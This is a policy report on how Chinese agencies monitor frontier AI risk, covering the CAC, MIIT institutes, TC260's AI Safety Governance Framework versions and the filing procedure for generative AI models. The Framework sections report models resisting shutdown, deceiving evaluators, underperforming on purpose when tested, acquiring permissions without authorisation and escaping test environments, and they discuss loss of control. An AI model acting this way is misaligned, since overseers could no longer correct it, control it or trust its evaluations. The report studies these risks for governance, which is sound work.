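# How the Chinese state monitors frontier AI risk

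## The Chinese bodies that track AI risk

Frontier AI means general-purpose AI models at or near the most capable level of their time. Governments monitor it by repeatedly collecting and assessing information about what such models can do, what harm they might cause and what has already gone wrong. Officials can use this information to hold back a dangerous service, warn the users of a faulty one, or write a standard before a problem spreads. A single test before release does not provide enough information. Hu Naying, who works on safety governance at a Chinese state think tank, explained why in 新华网's *AI越界警示* (2026), a commentary on the website of the state news agency Xinhua. Developers update a model after its test, connect it to new tools and widen its permissions. An AI agent, a system that carries out tasks with software instead of only answering questions, can also hide a harmful action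 among many ordinary ones, and anyone who reads only its final answer will miss it. Hu added that Chinese methods for monitoring deployed models still need work.

No single Chinese agency monitors frontier AI risk. Ministries, regulators and institutes share the work, and Beijing "still lacks a clearly empowered frontier-AI risk evaluator", according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (July 2026). The analysis also describes an "expertise-authority gap" in Beijing and Washington, meaning that few people can both test a model and give orders to its developer. The Communist Party resolved in July 2024 to build a supervision system for AI safety. More than two years later, the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, was still calling for a comprehensive system to prevent and control AI risks, according to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control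 system* (2026).

The National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning agency, is the closest thing to a coordinator. Matt Sheehan writes in *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, a mid-2026 map of the bureaucracy, that the leadership apparently gave it this role after ChatGPT appeared but never announced it, and that nobody outside can say how well the arrangement works. In practice, agencies act separately. When an AI agent called OpenClaw spread through China in early 2026, the industry ministry's vulnerability database, the national cyber emergency centre and the intelligence service each issued its own warning between February and late March, according to Concordia AI's newsletter, AI Safety in China.

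### Who answers to whom

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) has the most power over developers. It regulates internet content, data and public AI services, and it has led the writing and enforcement of China's binding AI rules. It also serves as the office of a Party commission whose chair, Cai Qi, is Xi Jinping's chief of staff, so its findings can reach the top leadership through few intermediaries. Its director is also a deputy head of the Party's Propaganda Department, which fits the CAC's record. By Sheehan's account, it spent most of the past five years examining AI for politically sensitive output and turned to cyberattacks, psychological harm and the risks of agents only in about the last two.

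The CAC learns much of what it knows about models through filing (*bei'an*), in which a provider submits a security assessment to the CAC before offering a generative AI service to the Chinese public. An application that only calls a model someone else has filed goes through a lighter step, registration with a local cyberspace office. Providers had completed 1,245 filings and 955 registrations by 31 October 2026, according to *国家网信办：9—10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (孙, 2026), which relays the CAC's announcement.

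Two technical bodies work under the CAC. TC260, the national standards committee on cybersecurity, writes most Chinese AI safety standards. It formally belongs to the national standards organisation but takes guidance from the CAC. The standards organisation often withholds the full text of new standards for months, according to CSET's *Translation Snapshot Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards*. CNCERT, the national computer emergency response centre, handles cyber incidents and warnings. Cyber Policy Portal's *National Computer Network Emergency Response Technical Team/Coordination Center of China (CNCERT/CC)* describes it as "non-governmental" and non-profit, but CNCERT used the same label in a 2015 conference presentation while placing itself under the industry ministry, and Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, count it among the organisations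 under the CAC. TC260 and CNCERT together issued version 2.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework (the Framework), the state's list of AI risks.

The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) oversees the technology industry and co-signs the CAC's AI rules. Institutes it controls do much of the technical work behind those rules. The best known is Hu's employer, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), which has evaluated AI products since 2018 and also runs the country's main AI industry alliance. A sister institute, the National Industrial Information Security Development Research Centre, began recruiting companies and experts in July 2026 to build a safety benchmark (Chen, 2026, *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*). The planned benchmark covers content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy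 and trustworthiness. CAICT had released the second version of its own safety benchmark five months earlier, so two MIIT institutes are now working on overlapping tests.

Two security ministries also monitor AI. The Ministry of State Security runs China's intelligence service and secret police and reports to the Party's top political-legal body (Martin, 2026, *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*). It takes part in testing for cyber vulnerabilities but publishes little beyond user guidance and the occasional article by its minister. The Ministry of Public Security runs the police. In 2026 its cybersecurity bureau sent local officers to inspect models and services that had already completed filing or registration, and on 6 December it published a short summary, reported by the business newspaper 每日经济新闻 (2026, *公安部网安局：生成式人工智能安全，需要我们共同维护*). The bureau concluded that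 most operators put their protective effort into reducing the model's wrong statements and lack verifiable control over its outputs and data. It also wrote that filing, the CAC's main channel, is an entry procedure and not proof of safety, which is a fairly blunt comment from another arm of the same state.

City governments back two more institutions. Shanghai's acting mayor unveiled the Shanghai AI Laboratory in July 2020 (He, 2020, *Shanghai launches dedicated AI lab at WAIC*). MERICS's *Profile* places it among the state-backed laboratories that lead China's advanced AI development, so it builds the same kind of model that it tests for danger.

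The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance (Beijing-AISI) is smaller, and sources disagree about who oversees it and when it began. Asia Society puts it under the Chinese Academy of Sciences, but Beijing Normal University, whose researchers work with the institute, names the Beijing Municipal Bureau of Economy and Information Technology as its supervisor. The bureau probably has formal control, and the institute seems to be linked to the academy through its head, Zeng Yi, who is a scientist there. Asia Society dates the institute to February 2025, while DigiChina's *What do we know about China’s new AI safety institute?* dates its launch to September 2024.

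| Body | Answers to | Information it receives | What it publishes | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAC | Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission (Party) | Security assessments from providers that file | Rules; running totals of filings and registrations | Sheehan; 孙 |
| MIIT | State Council, China's cabinet | Software vulnerabilities; technical work from its institutes | Vulnerability warnings; rules it co-signs | Sheehan; AI Safety in China |
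| Ministry of State Security | The Party's top political-legal body | Intelligence; results of cyber vulnerability tests | User guidance; articles by the minister | Martin; Sheehan |
| Ministry of Public Security | State Council | Findings of police inspections | Brief summaries without company names | 每日经济新闻 |
| TC260 | National standards organisation, with CAC guidance | Drafts and advice from companies, institutes and laboratories | Standards, practice guides, the Framework | Sheehan and Singer |
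| CNCERT | CAC | Incident and vulnerability reports from partner organisations | Alerts and security guidance | Cyber Policy Portal; CNCERT |
| CAICT | MIIT | Results of its own tests on companies' models and agents | Reports; scores without company names | AI Safety in China |
| National Industrial Information Security Development Research Centre | MIIT | Applications from companies and experts to help build its benchmark | Notices; the benchmark was at the recruiting stage in July 2026 | Chen |
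| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Its government backers | Results of its own tests on Chinese and foreign models | Papers, benchmarks, a risk management framework | MERICS; Asia Society |
| Beijing-AISI | Beijing's economy and information technology bureau | Its own research and that of partner teams | Research and security tools | Beijing Normal University; Beijing-AISI |

These bodies share more people than the table suggests. In March 2026 TC260 set up a working group solely for AI, chaired by Zhou Bowen, the director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Its vice-chairs come from CNCERT, CAICT, a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security and the China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center. So some of the people who test models now help write the standards, which slightly narrows the gap between expertise and authority. Several of the institutes also belong to a network called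 the China AI Safety and Development Association. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* found in 2025 that the association had no dedicated staff and no budget of its own.

### Whose view is "the Chinese view"?

A regulator such as the CAC can keep a service off the market. *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, a 2024 survey of government-linked institutions, judges that the CAC would probably be the body to block a model if China ever did so on safety grounds. An institute that belongs to a ministry, such as CAICT, has no such power. CAICT can give a model a poor score, but companies take its tests largely because a good score helps them sell. Its reports are influential because ministry officials use its work, but a signed commentary like Hu's does not commit MIIT to anything.

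State-backed laboratories are further removed from the government. They depend on its support and follow its priorities, but their researchers publish much as academics do, and the findings in their papers are their own. Concordia AI is outside the state. It studies AI safety, brings Chinese and foreign experts together, and in July 2025 jointly published a framework for managing frontier AI risks with the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Independence is relative here, since *Chinese AISI Counterparts* cautions that universities and companies in China often have closer government ties than their counterparts elsewhere.

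Concordia also shapes what foreigners know. The survey's systematic search of English-language sources covered only three sets of publications, including Concordia's. Concordia exists to promote AI safety, so it has good reason to notice every sign that Chinese officials care about the issue. Its reporting is detailed and often careful about what remains unclear, but readers who rely on it alone may overestimate official concern.

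A dispute from 2025 turns on exactly these differences. In December 2024 seventeen Chinese companies signed safety commitments that CAICT's industry alliance had drawn up, and Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment saw in them a surprising agreement between American and Chinese developers about catastrophic risk. Alex Colville of the China Media Project objected that ten of the seventeen had also contributed to a standard on generative AI that the CAC released in March 2025. That standard lists 31 risks, and violations of "core socialist values", such as undermining national unity, come at the top. (The new benchmark of the National Industrial Information Security Development Research Centre also covers 31 risks, so the centre has probably taken over the list.)

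The commitments are voluntary, but according to Colville, a model must meet the standard before its developer can legally launch it in China. The standard is therefore better evidence of what the state enforces. The Framework falls somewhere between the two because it is not binding, but the CAC guided its drafting, and contributors included Alibaba and Huawei. Sheehan and Singer treat it as a guide to what China's technical advisers worry about and to the standards that may follow, which seems the right way to use it.

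### *Anquan*, loss of control and open weights

Part of Colville's disagreement with Singer stems from the Chinese word *anquan*, which means both safety (protection from accidents) and security (protection from enemies). Nyman, a scholar of Chinese security politics, adds that its meaning also overlaps with stability. English translators render the word differently. For example, TC260's new group is the "AI Safety Working Group" in Concordia's newsletter and the "AI Safety/Security Working Group" in Sheehan's map.

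Translating *anquan* as "safety" can mislead. The police bureau's December notice describes shortcomings in information, network and data security, all of them *anquan*, but its title translates naturally as a call to uphold generative AI safety, which might lead an English reader to expect tests for dangerous capabilities. When Chen Yixin listed six major AI risks in the CAC's journal in September 2026, he began with threats to political, institutional and ideological security. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* cites Sheehan's earlier observation that the Party's stock phrase about keeping AI "safe/secure, reliable and controllable" has mostly referred to national security and sovereign control over the technology. A reader therefore has to judge what *anquan* means in a document from the risks it names.

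Loss of control (*shikong*) means that an AI system acts outside effective human direction, but Chinese officials use the term for problems of very different scale. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) traces the more serious sense to the Framework of 2024, which does not rule out that a future AI might copy itself, seek power and compete with humans for control. The milder sense appears in joint guidelines on agents from May 2026, which list "operational loss of control" alongside data poisoning and system vulnerabilities. An agent that deletes the wrong files would fit only the milder sense.

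An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify, even if the developer keeps the training data private. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* uses nearly the same definition. Chinese laboratories have become leading publishers of such models, and version 2.0 of the Framework warned that open-weight models make it easier for criminals to train malicious ones. They are also harder to monitor, because the monitoring system relies on providers filing the services they offer to the Chinese public, and filing does not cover someone who downloads the weights and retrains the model in private.

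## The AI Safety Governance Framework as the state's list of risks

The AI Safety Governance Framework lists the risks of AI and recommends measures to developers, operators, users and officials. TC260 published version 1.0 on 9 September 2024, version 2.0 on 15 September 2025 and version 3.0 on 14 September 2026, each during China's national cybersecurity week. The versions share a basic structure, so a reader can compare them to see which risks TC260 has added, moved or reworded.

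The Framework is a fairly loose risk register. A company's risk register normally records how likely each risk is, who has to deal with it and when it was last reviewed. In TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), the entries on models, data and agents describe each risk in a sentence or two and don't estimate its likelihood. They also don't mark what has changed since the year before, so readers have to compare the versions themselves.

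### Who writes it, and on what evidence

The CAC guides work on the framework and TC260 organises it. The release notice for version 3.0, 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), names two of the drafting bodies: the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies, a think tank under the CAC, and the CAC's own Data and Technology Support Centre. It also mentions research institutes and companies without naming them. CNCERT, which issued version 2.0 with TC260, is not named but may be among the unnamed contributors.

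Companies have contributed to every version. *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, an article in the technology policy newsletter Geopolitechs, reports that TC260 gathered input from across the AI community for version 1.0 and aimed for a text that industry would accept. *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management* (Lin, 2025) lists "leading enterprises" among the partners for version 2.0. Firms therefore help to describe their own models in the Framework. They know the technology best, but drafting by consensus probably favours broad wording that no company has reason to oppose.

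Neither the release notice nor the preface to version 3.0 explains how a risk gets onto the list or who decides. They say only that the drafters updated the classification to keep up with the times. The case of agents suggests one route. Wen Yuheng, a scholar of AI law at the China University of Political Science and Law, dates the move from models that answer questions to agents that carry out tasks to the end of 2025. Several agencies issued warnings about the agent OpenClaw in early 2026, and the joint guidelines on agents followed in May. Geopolitechs noted that those guidelines devote much space to decision boundaries, traceability and human oversight. By September, agents had their own heading among the Framework's application risks. If this sequence is typical, the Framework is more a yearly consolidation of what agencies already worry about than an early warning.

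Version 3.0 cites little evidence for the risks it lists. It illustrates some of them with boxed cases. The first box, on unintended autonomous behaviour, cites "relevant industry reports" without naming a model, developer, laboratory or date. Readers cannot tell whether any Chinese institute reproduced the behaviour or whether the drafters took it from foreign companies' publications. The box also uses neither the security assessments that providers send to the CAC nor CAICT's test results, the two sources one would expect a state register to use. The second box, on autonomous cyberattack, refers to "relevant research and tests".

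The vagueness may have a diplomatic reason. In a newspaper column, *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, Thorbecke (2026) discusses recent incidents in which agents escaped their test environments and breached other systems. The examples include both American and Chinese models. Naming a Chinese developer in an official document would embarrass a national champion, and naming only American ones would look like propaganda. But leaving out the names makes it hard for other testers to learn from the box.

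The Framework is also written for foreign readers. TC260 supplied its own English text of version 1.0. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, reproduces it in *AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0* (2024). The introduction presents the Framework as a way to carry out the Global AI Governance Initiative, China's diplomatic proposal on AI. Version 3.0 again includes a full English translation. Some of the Framework's language about humanity's shared risks is therefore probably meant for other governments as much as for Chinese developers.

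### How the three versions differ

Version 1.0 of the framework sorted risks into two classes, those inherent in the technology and those that arise when people apply it. Version 2.0 added a third class for derivative risks, meaning wider effects such as lost jobs and ethical problems. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* says that version 2.0 refined the classification but kept the structure of principles, risks, technical measures and guidelines. Version 3.0 keeps the three classes and gives agents, robots and cyberattacks separate headings.

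| Risk | Version 1.0 (2024) | Version 2.0 (2025) | Version 3.0 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | A future AI might compete with humans for control | A sudden leap in intelligence might lead to the same outcome; prevention becomes a principle | AI already shows signs of speeding up its own improvement; agents acting out of control are a "prominent" risk |
| Cyberattack | People use AI to attack faster and with less skill | Still mainly misuse by people | An agent might also start an attack that nobody asked for |
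| Biological and chemical misuse | AI helps non-experts design or obtain weapons | Weapons knowledge held in models might escape existing controls | Not among the new dangers named in the preface |
| Open-weight models | Flaws in a foundation model spread to the models built on it | Criminals can train malicious models more easily | Users can strip out safeguards, and nobody can repair every copy |
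| Agents | No heading of their own | No heading of their own | A separate heading with four entries, and an appendix |

The description of cyberattack risk changed the most. Version 1.0 covered people using AI to find vulnerabilities, write malicious code or send convincing phishing emails. Version 3.0 keeps this risk and adds the possibility that an agent with a legitimate task might break its rules, form the intention to attack and carry out the attack by itself. In a serious case, this could cause a widespread incident with no warning. The usual monitoring of hackers would not help much here, since no human would be carrying out the attack.

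The AI Safety Governance Framework also warns that existing cyber defenses, which rely on fixed rules and samples of known attacks, face structural failure against attacks that adapt. It adds that uneven AI development upsets the balance of cyber capabilities. It names no country, but the remark seems to refer to the United States, whose best models are ahead of China's.

The trend is less clear for biological and chemical weapons. Version 1.0 listed them under dual-use technology, together with nuclear weapons, missiles and AI-designed cyber weapons. Version 2.0 gave weapons knowledge more attention, and Matt Sheehan and Scott Singer highlighted chemical and biological misuse in their analysis for the Carnegie Endowment (2025). The preface to version 3.0 names automated cyberattacks and the spread of digital risks into the physical world as the year's new dangers, and does not mention weapons.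 A preface about the past year naturally concentrates on what changed, so TC260 may still be worried about weapons, but the drafters' attention has clearly moved towards agents and cyberattacks. Version 3.0 also calls for active study of shared norms for catastrophic AI risks, but does not specify there what the norms would contain.

Version 3.0 is surprisingly even-handed about open-weight models. According to TC260, users can remove, weaken or bypass an open model's safeguards, and its developer cannot send a fix to every copy. In the same entry, TC260 faults closed models because their developers design the safeguards alone, the rules are opaque, users cannot adjust them and outsiders can hardly audit them. The Straits Times reports that Chinese developers defend open weights partly by arguing that cybersecurity teams can inspect and modify such models for defensive work. China has good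 reason to present openness as a trade-off because its laboratories lead in open-weight models.

TC260 still wants to limit how people use open-source models. In 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), a state television interviewer described version 3.0 as setting out prohibited conduct for people who download and use them. That might influence companies, which could lose their reputation or licence, but a prohibition in a guidance document seems close to useless against a person who retrains a downloaded model at home.

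### Three ways of describing loss of control

Version 1.0 put loss of control last among the ethical risks, at the end of a long list, and treated it as a remote possibility. The entry described an AI that might acquire resources, copy itself, become self-aware and compete with humans for control. It included no mechanism or date, and nothing that a regulator could have measured.

Version 2.0 added that the behavior described in version 1.0 might result from a sudden leap in AI's intelligence, beyond what anyone expected. TC260 also made preventing loss of control a governing principle, alongside trustworthy applications, and added an appendix of fundamental principles for trustworthy AI that require ultimate human control. China Daily (2025) reported that Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, called this a "major leap" in the logic of governance. Wang thought the aim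 had moved from preventing particular risks to keeping the technology under human control. Wang published the commentary on the CAC's website, so the regulator was presumably comfortable with that view. A sudden leap in intelligence would be hard to monitor, because by definition earlier measurements would not have predicted it.

Version 3.0 says in its preface that AI "has already shown" a self-accelerating trend in which models and algorithms learn, optimise and recursively improve themselves. (Recursive improvement means that a better AI helps to build a still better one, which then does the same.) Version 3.0 adds that the speed and direction of this progress might exceed what humans can foresee and control, and that this calls for attention and vigilance.

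TC260 treats self-acceleration as something people can observe now, which is a bolder claim about the cause than the earlier wording made. The preface is also more cautious about the outcome, leaving out the self-aware machine that seizes power. These changes make the wording more useful for monitoring, because an institute could track how much of a laboratory's research AI carries out or how quickly one generation of models follows another. However, the preface proposes no such indicators and cites no evidence for the trend.

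Official language grew stronger elsewhere too. TC260 released version 3.0 a day after the state security ministry published an article on AI risks. In mid-November *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theoretical journal, published a warning about an "intelligence explosion" in which AI could develop goals contrary to human expectations and threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) relays Sheehan's view that this was the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. The post adds that the *Qiushi* piece doesn't call for slowing down, and that some readers may take it as the journal's opinion rather than a change of policy.

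Thorbecke treats the Framework's "self-accelerating" line as evidence that Beijing recognises the danger, and argues that the United States and China should slow their race and let companies and researchers exchange safety information directly. That is a reasonable use of the line, but most of the practical text in version 3.0 deals with smaller problems. The principle on loss of control gives agents' behaviour as its example of a prominent risk, which covers both the milder and the extreme senses of the term. The change in wording is good evidence that advisers close to the CAC now take the larger risk seriously, but weaker evidence that anybody in the government has begun to measure it.

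### What version 3.0 lists

The framework first lists inherent risks, in seventeen entries on models, algorithms, data and computing infrastructure. Many would be familiar to any AI engineer. Models invent facts, discriminate, leak personal information and fail when conditions change. Attackers poison training data or hide malicious instructions in a model's input. A newer entry covers synthetic data, which AI generates. A model trained on too much of it without proper checks may lose rare but important information and amplify old errors.

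Under supply-chain security, TC260 lists the danger that "individual countries" will use technological monopolies and export controls to cut off chips, software and services. This plainly refers to American restrictions on chip sales. The risk has little to do with accidents or attackers, but the framework lists it alongside hallucinations and data leaks, which again shows how broad the term *anquan* is.

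The most important entry for monitoring concerns models that depart from expected behaviour. To finish a task, a model may break rules, acquire permissions or resources without authorisation and get around safeguards. It may also deceive evaluators or hide what it can do. In the reported examples in the accompanying box, some models refused to shut down and interfered with the shutdown mechanism. Others recognised that they were being tested and deliberately performed worse or concealed what they had done. Still others broke out of an isolated test environment and entered real outside systems to improve their scores.

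The AI Safety Governance Framework concludes that such behaviour makes a model harder to control and interrupt, and that it calls the validity of safety evaluations into question. The doubt about evaluations is a serious admission for the state, because much of Chinese AI oversight relies on tests. If a model can recognise a test and behave well until it is over, a good result is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. The box doesn't say how often this happens, but the phrase "individual models" suggests that the drafters consider it rare.

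The second class, application risks, opens with agents. An agent may receive too many permissions, or an attacker may steal its credentials. It may misunderstand what the user wants, or someone may divert it towards another goal. The tools it calls may be compromised or return false data. An agent may also store a false or planted fact in memory and act on it weeks later, when nobody remembers where it came from. This last risk hardly exists for a chatbot that forgets each conversation, which helps explain why the framework gives agents a separate heading.

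In a state television interview reprinted in 杭州网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), Wen Yuheng argued that people in the internet age projected their real-world activities into virtual space, whereas what an agent does in virtual space now affects the physical world. The Framework's heading on embodied AI, meaning AI that controls a body such as a robot or vehicle, reflects the same idea. Bad lighting or a false signal can cause errors in a robot's sensors, and a hallucination that would only be annoying in a chatbot can injure someone in a factory or operating theatre. The drafters also worry that the failure of one warehouse robot or connected car may spread to others in its group.

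The next heading is cyberattack. In the second box, TC260 refers to research and tests in which advanced models repeatedly completed simulated attacks with many steps, broke through the limits of a test environment and connected to outside networks. Models can do this because they have become better at writing code and planning long tasks, and because people have given agents access to networks, programs and files. If limits on behaviour, isolation of the test environment or live monitoring is too weak, mistaken reasoning can lead directly to a real operation.

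The third class, derivative risks, covers the effects of AI on social structures, the environment, culture and ethics. It also includes the possibility that AI might escape human control. Deception of evaluators and unauthorised access to resources, which are likely early signs of such an escape, are listed under inherent risks instead. An official who looked for evidence of loss of control only in the third class would therefore miss the most useful entries.

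The rest of the document covers remedies, which include technical countermeasures, government policy and regulatory sandboxes (supervised settings in which companies can try out new products and correct mistakes). It also has separate guidelines for people who develop models, deploy applications, run them or use them. Appendix 2 is a risk management framework for agents. It is nine pages long, almost a fifth of the Chinese text and longer than either of the other appendices, which is another sign that the drafters were paying particular attention to agents in 2026.

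### Grading a system

TC260 wants the controls on an AI product to depend on its risk. Version 2.0 introduced principles for grading risks, and Appendix 1 of version 3.0 contains the current ones. The grade depends on the scenario in which people use a system, its level of intelligence and the scale of its use. Operators and officials should match their measures to the grade. Wen said in the television interview that safety requirements go up when developers discover a higher risk and can come down when the risk is lower.

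Suppose, for example, that a chain of forty hospitals uses an AI agent to order medicines. The agent reads stock levels and patient records, predicts what each ward will need and places the orders without waiting for a pharmacist to approve them.

- **Scenario:** the risk is high, because a wrong order could leave patients without treatment and the agent handles sensitive records.
- **Level of intelligence:** this is also fairly high. The agent plans several steps ahead and acts through other software, although its task is narrow.
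- **Scale:** forty hospitals is well short of national use, but one fault could affect all of them on the same day.

Overall, the agent belongs towards the upper end of any sensible scale. The hospitals should probably have a pharmacist approve unusual orders, keep a log of the agent's actions and test it again after each update. If the same model only answered questions about visiting hours at one clinic, it would rate low in all three respects and need much lighter controls.

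The example also shows a weakness in grading AI by its use, because a frontier model has no settled use while its developer is still testing it. The model might be extremely capable, but its scenario is a laboratory and its scale is a handful of researchers, so it could receive a modest grade if the three dimensions count equally. Yet the boxed cases include models that broke out of this kind of test. Grading by use makes sense for hospital software and customer service, but for frontier AI risk, a high level of capability should be enough by itself to trigger strict controls.

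### The call for monitoring

The principle on loss of control also contains the Framework's clearest statement about monitoring. TC260 calls for a system of laws and regulations, technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response, so that AI always remains under human control. The verb it uses means "to promote the construction of", which suggests that the system is still incomplete. Some parts exist, including a separate TC260 guideline on emergency response. Under a neighbouring principle, officials should track AI trends closely and respond quickly.

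Staff of the two named drafting bodies were open about the gaps. Wang Zhiwei, a division head at the CAC's Data and Technology Support Centre, was interviewed in 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), on China National Radio's website. Wang said that China urgently needs regular professional tests for contaminated training data and backdoors in open-source components, and of the strength of models' guardrails. Wang also wanted better coordination where AI risks overlap with data security and the protection of personal information. The admission is useful because it comes from the regulator's technical centre and concerns quite basic tests. If China does not yet routinely check for contaminated training data, it probably has not made much progress on routine checks for deception.

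Li Yangchun of the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies described the intended arrangement in the same report. Companies assess themselves, third parties verify the results, and regulators review some cases and carry out spot checks. Testers are meant to change the content and setting of their tests as the technology develops. The arrangement would spare the state from testing every product, but it depends heavily on the companies' self-assessments. A regulator who checks a sample of them can catch careless or dishonest work, but will find it much harder to notice a dangerous ability that neither the company nor the third party thought to look for.

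The report also includes a proposal by Tang Ning of the China Cybersecurity Industry Alliance that industry bodies collect case studies and pass on incident notices to users and security firms. The case studies could give future versions of the Framework firmer evidence than unnamed industry reports.

### Guidance that regulators can use as a yardstick

The Framework is not law, and ignoring one of its recommendations is not in itself an offence. Geopolitechs called version 1.0 a governance "toolbox" whose main value was to prepare the ground for more detailed rules. AGORA's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0 (TC260)* (2024), an entry in a foreign collection of AI policy documents, marks it as "enacted" and as applying mainly to the private sector. TC260 did formally issue it, and companies are its main audience, but this description can give the impression that it is binding.

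Wen Yuheng nevertheless thinks that companies should treat the Framework as more than advice. Wen told state television that regulators can use it as a ruler when they supervise companies, so companies should measure themselves against it first, and that those that do will also find it easier to win users' trust. China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) puts the point more mildly in English, calling the Framework a "benchmark" that regulators "may follow".

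The Framework merits serious attention because the CAC, which decides which AI services can reach the public, guided the drafting, and its technical centre took part. An official who has to judge an unfamiliar AI agent will naturally turn to the list that colleagues have just written. Companies know this, and a cautious legal department would probably go through the Framework before a product launch even if no rule required it.

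But Wen is a law professor, not a regulator, and the remark concerns what officials can do with the text, not what they have done. The entries are also too general to measure much. An inspector could ask whether a company has considered the risk that its model deceives evaluators, and a company with no answer would look bad, but the entry doesn't specify which test to run or what result would be unacceptable. In practice the Framework seems more suitable as a checklist than as a measuring tool, and inspectors who want pass marks will have to take them from the technical standards that TC260 writes separately.

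## What developers must tell the state when they file a model

Unlike the Framework, the filing procedure has pass marks. A company tests its model against a national standard and sends the CAC the results, along with other documents and accounts for trying out the model. But the CAC built the procedure mainly to control the content that AI services provide to the public, and officials learn much less from it about frontier risk.

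### The legal basis

Filing began with recommendation algorithms, the software that decides which video or news item a user sees next. Under rules in force since March 2022, providers must file such an algorithm and assess its security if it has "public opinion properties" or "social mobilization capabilities". In practice this means roughly any service aimed at the general public, according to *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*. Its pseudonymous author, Bit Wise, a contributor to the newsletter ChinaTalk, interviewed several Chinese lawyers who had guided AI companies through filing in 2024. The rules gave providers ten working days after launch to file, so the duty looked like simple registration of services already on the market.

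Rules on synthetic media followed in January 2023. They extended the filing duty to companies that supply the technology behind a service, as the law firm Han Kun explains in *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (2026), an overview of China's AI rules. Baidu, for example, filed its ERNIE model twice, once for its consumer app and website and once as a supplier to business customers.

The CAC and six other agencies then issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which took effect on 15 August 2023. Article 17 requires providers of public-facing services to carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms under the 2022 rules. The law firm Covington (2023) says providers must do both before launch, so the ten-day grace period no longer applies. App stores help with enforcement. Han Kun's analysis of the filing rules (2023) reports that, two weeks before the measures took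 effect, a leading app store operator removed nearly 100 ChatGPT-related apps because they lacked the necessary licences.

The CAC added a second filing procedure for generative AI, although the text of the new measures only applied the old one. Companies still file their algorithms, a step Bit Wise's sources described as largely a formality. Most public chatbots and image generators must then go through a separate filing for large models, in which officials test the model directly and often repeatedly. The CAC's published counts of generative AI services refer to this second filing. No regulation sets out the difference between the two filings. One lawyer told Bit Wise that the practice came first and that formal law-making may follow.

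### From the provincial office to a filing number

A filing guide from the Guangzhou city government describes the route in six steps:

1. The company contacts its provincial cyberspace office and receives the filing form.
2. It prepares the documents that the form and the assessment criteria call for.
3. Its own staff assess the model, write the report and set up test accounts.
4. It submits the documents and accounts to the provincial office.
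5. The provincial office reviews the documents and runs safety tests. If the result is unsatisfactory, the company revises its documents or adjusts the model and tries again. If it is satisfactory, the office passes the application to the central CAC.
6. The central CAC reviews the documents and the technology once more. It then issues a filing number or sends the company back to the start.

The filing documents describe the company, the service, how the algorithm works, the training data and content moderation. The company also submits its security assessment report, service agreement, privacy policy, rules for the people who label training data, test questions and list of blocked keywords.

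The test accounts are probably the most valuable part of the filing for monitoring. A company must provide some accounts with its extra moderation switched on and others with it switched off, which lets officials compare the finished product with the underlying model. If officials had only the moderated accounts, a good filter could hide the model's bad behavior from them.

It is less clear how thoroughly officials use the accounts. Some of Bit Wise's sources said that provincial offices ran their own tests, while others said that they only forwarded documents to Beijing. The practice may have differed between provinces. Some lawyers had heard that the CAC outsourced testing to other institutions, but Bit Wise could not establish which ones. Sources even disagreed about whether companies started the process themselves or waited for a request. These reports date from 2024, when the procedure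 was new and changed constantly, so officials may have settled some of these questions since.

Beijing officials announced in February 2026 that the city's average filing time had fallen to two months after they introduced one-on-one guidance for companies, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). The city had completed 216 filings by then, more than anywhere else in China.

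Registration, the lighter route for applications built on a filed model, does not require a security assessment report. This is sensible for a customer service bot that only passes questions to a filed model. It is harder to defend for an agent, because much of an agent's risk comes from the tools and permissions that its builder adds. Two applications could call the same filed model, one to answer questions about train times and the other to operate a user's bank account, and neither registration would include a security assessment report. (The second might attract other rules on financial services.)

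Once a service is running, its provider must display the model's name and its filing or registration number prominently or on the product page. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026) gives totals of 1,245 filings and 955 registrations by the end of October 2026. At the end of 2025, the totals were 748 and 435, according to *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026), a report by the regulatory news service MLex. Providers therefore completed 497 filings in the first ten months of 2026, compared with 446 in all of 2025. Registrations have sped up even more, from 133 in July and August, according to Yicai's *国家网信办：7月至8月新增124款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026), to 224 in September and October.

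These totals count services, most of which are far from the frontier, and the CAC publishes only successful filings. One lawyer told Bit Wise that a company can't really fail, since it can keep adjusting its model and trying again. In May 2024 the Chinese technology outlet 36kr counted 305 models in China, of which only about 45% had completed filing. Some of the others may have been stuck in the process, but 60 of the 305 came from academic institutions that perhaps never meant to release them. The CAC has since reported dealing with over 14,000 non-compliant AI products in the first phase of a clean-up campaign, according to the July 2026 AI bulletin of the law firm Merits & Tree. Products can break the rules in many ways besides lacking a filing number, but the figure is more than ten times the number of filed services, so a good deal of Chinese AI probably reaches the public without the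 CAC having examined it first.

### The 31 risks and their pass marks

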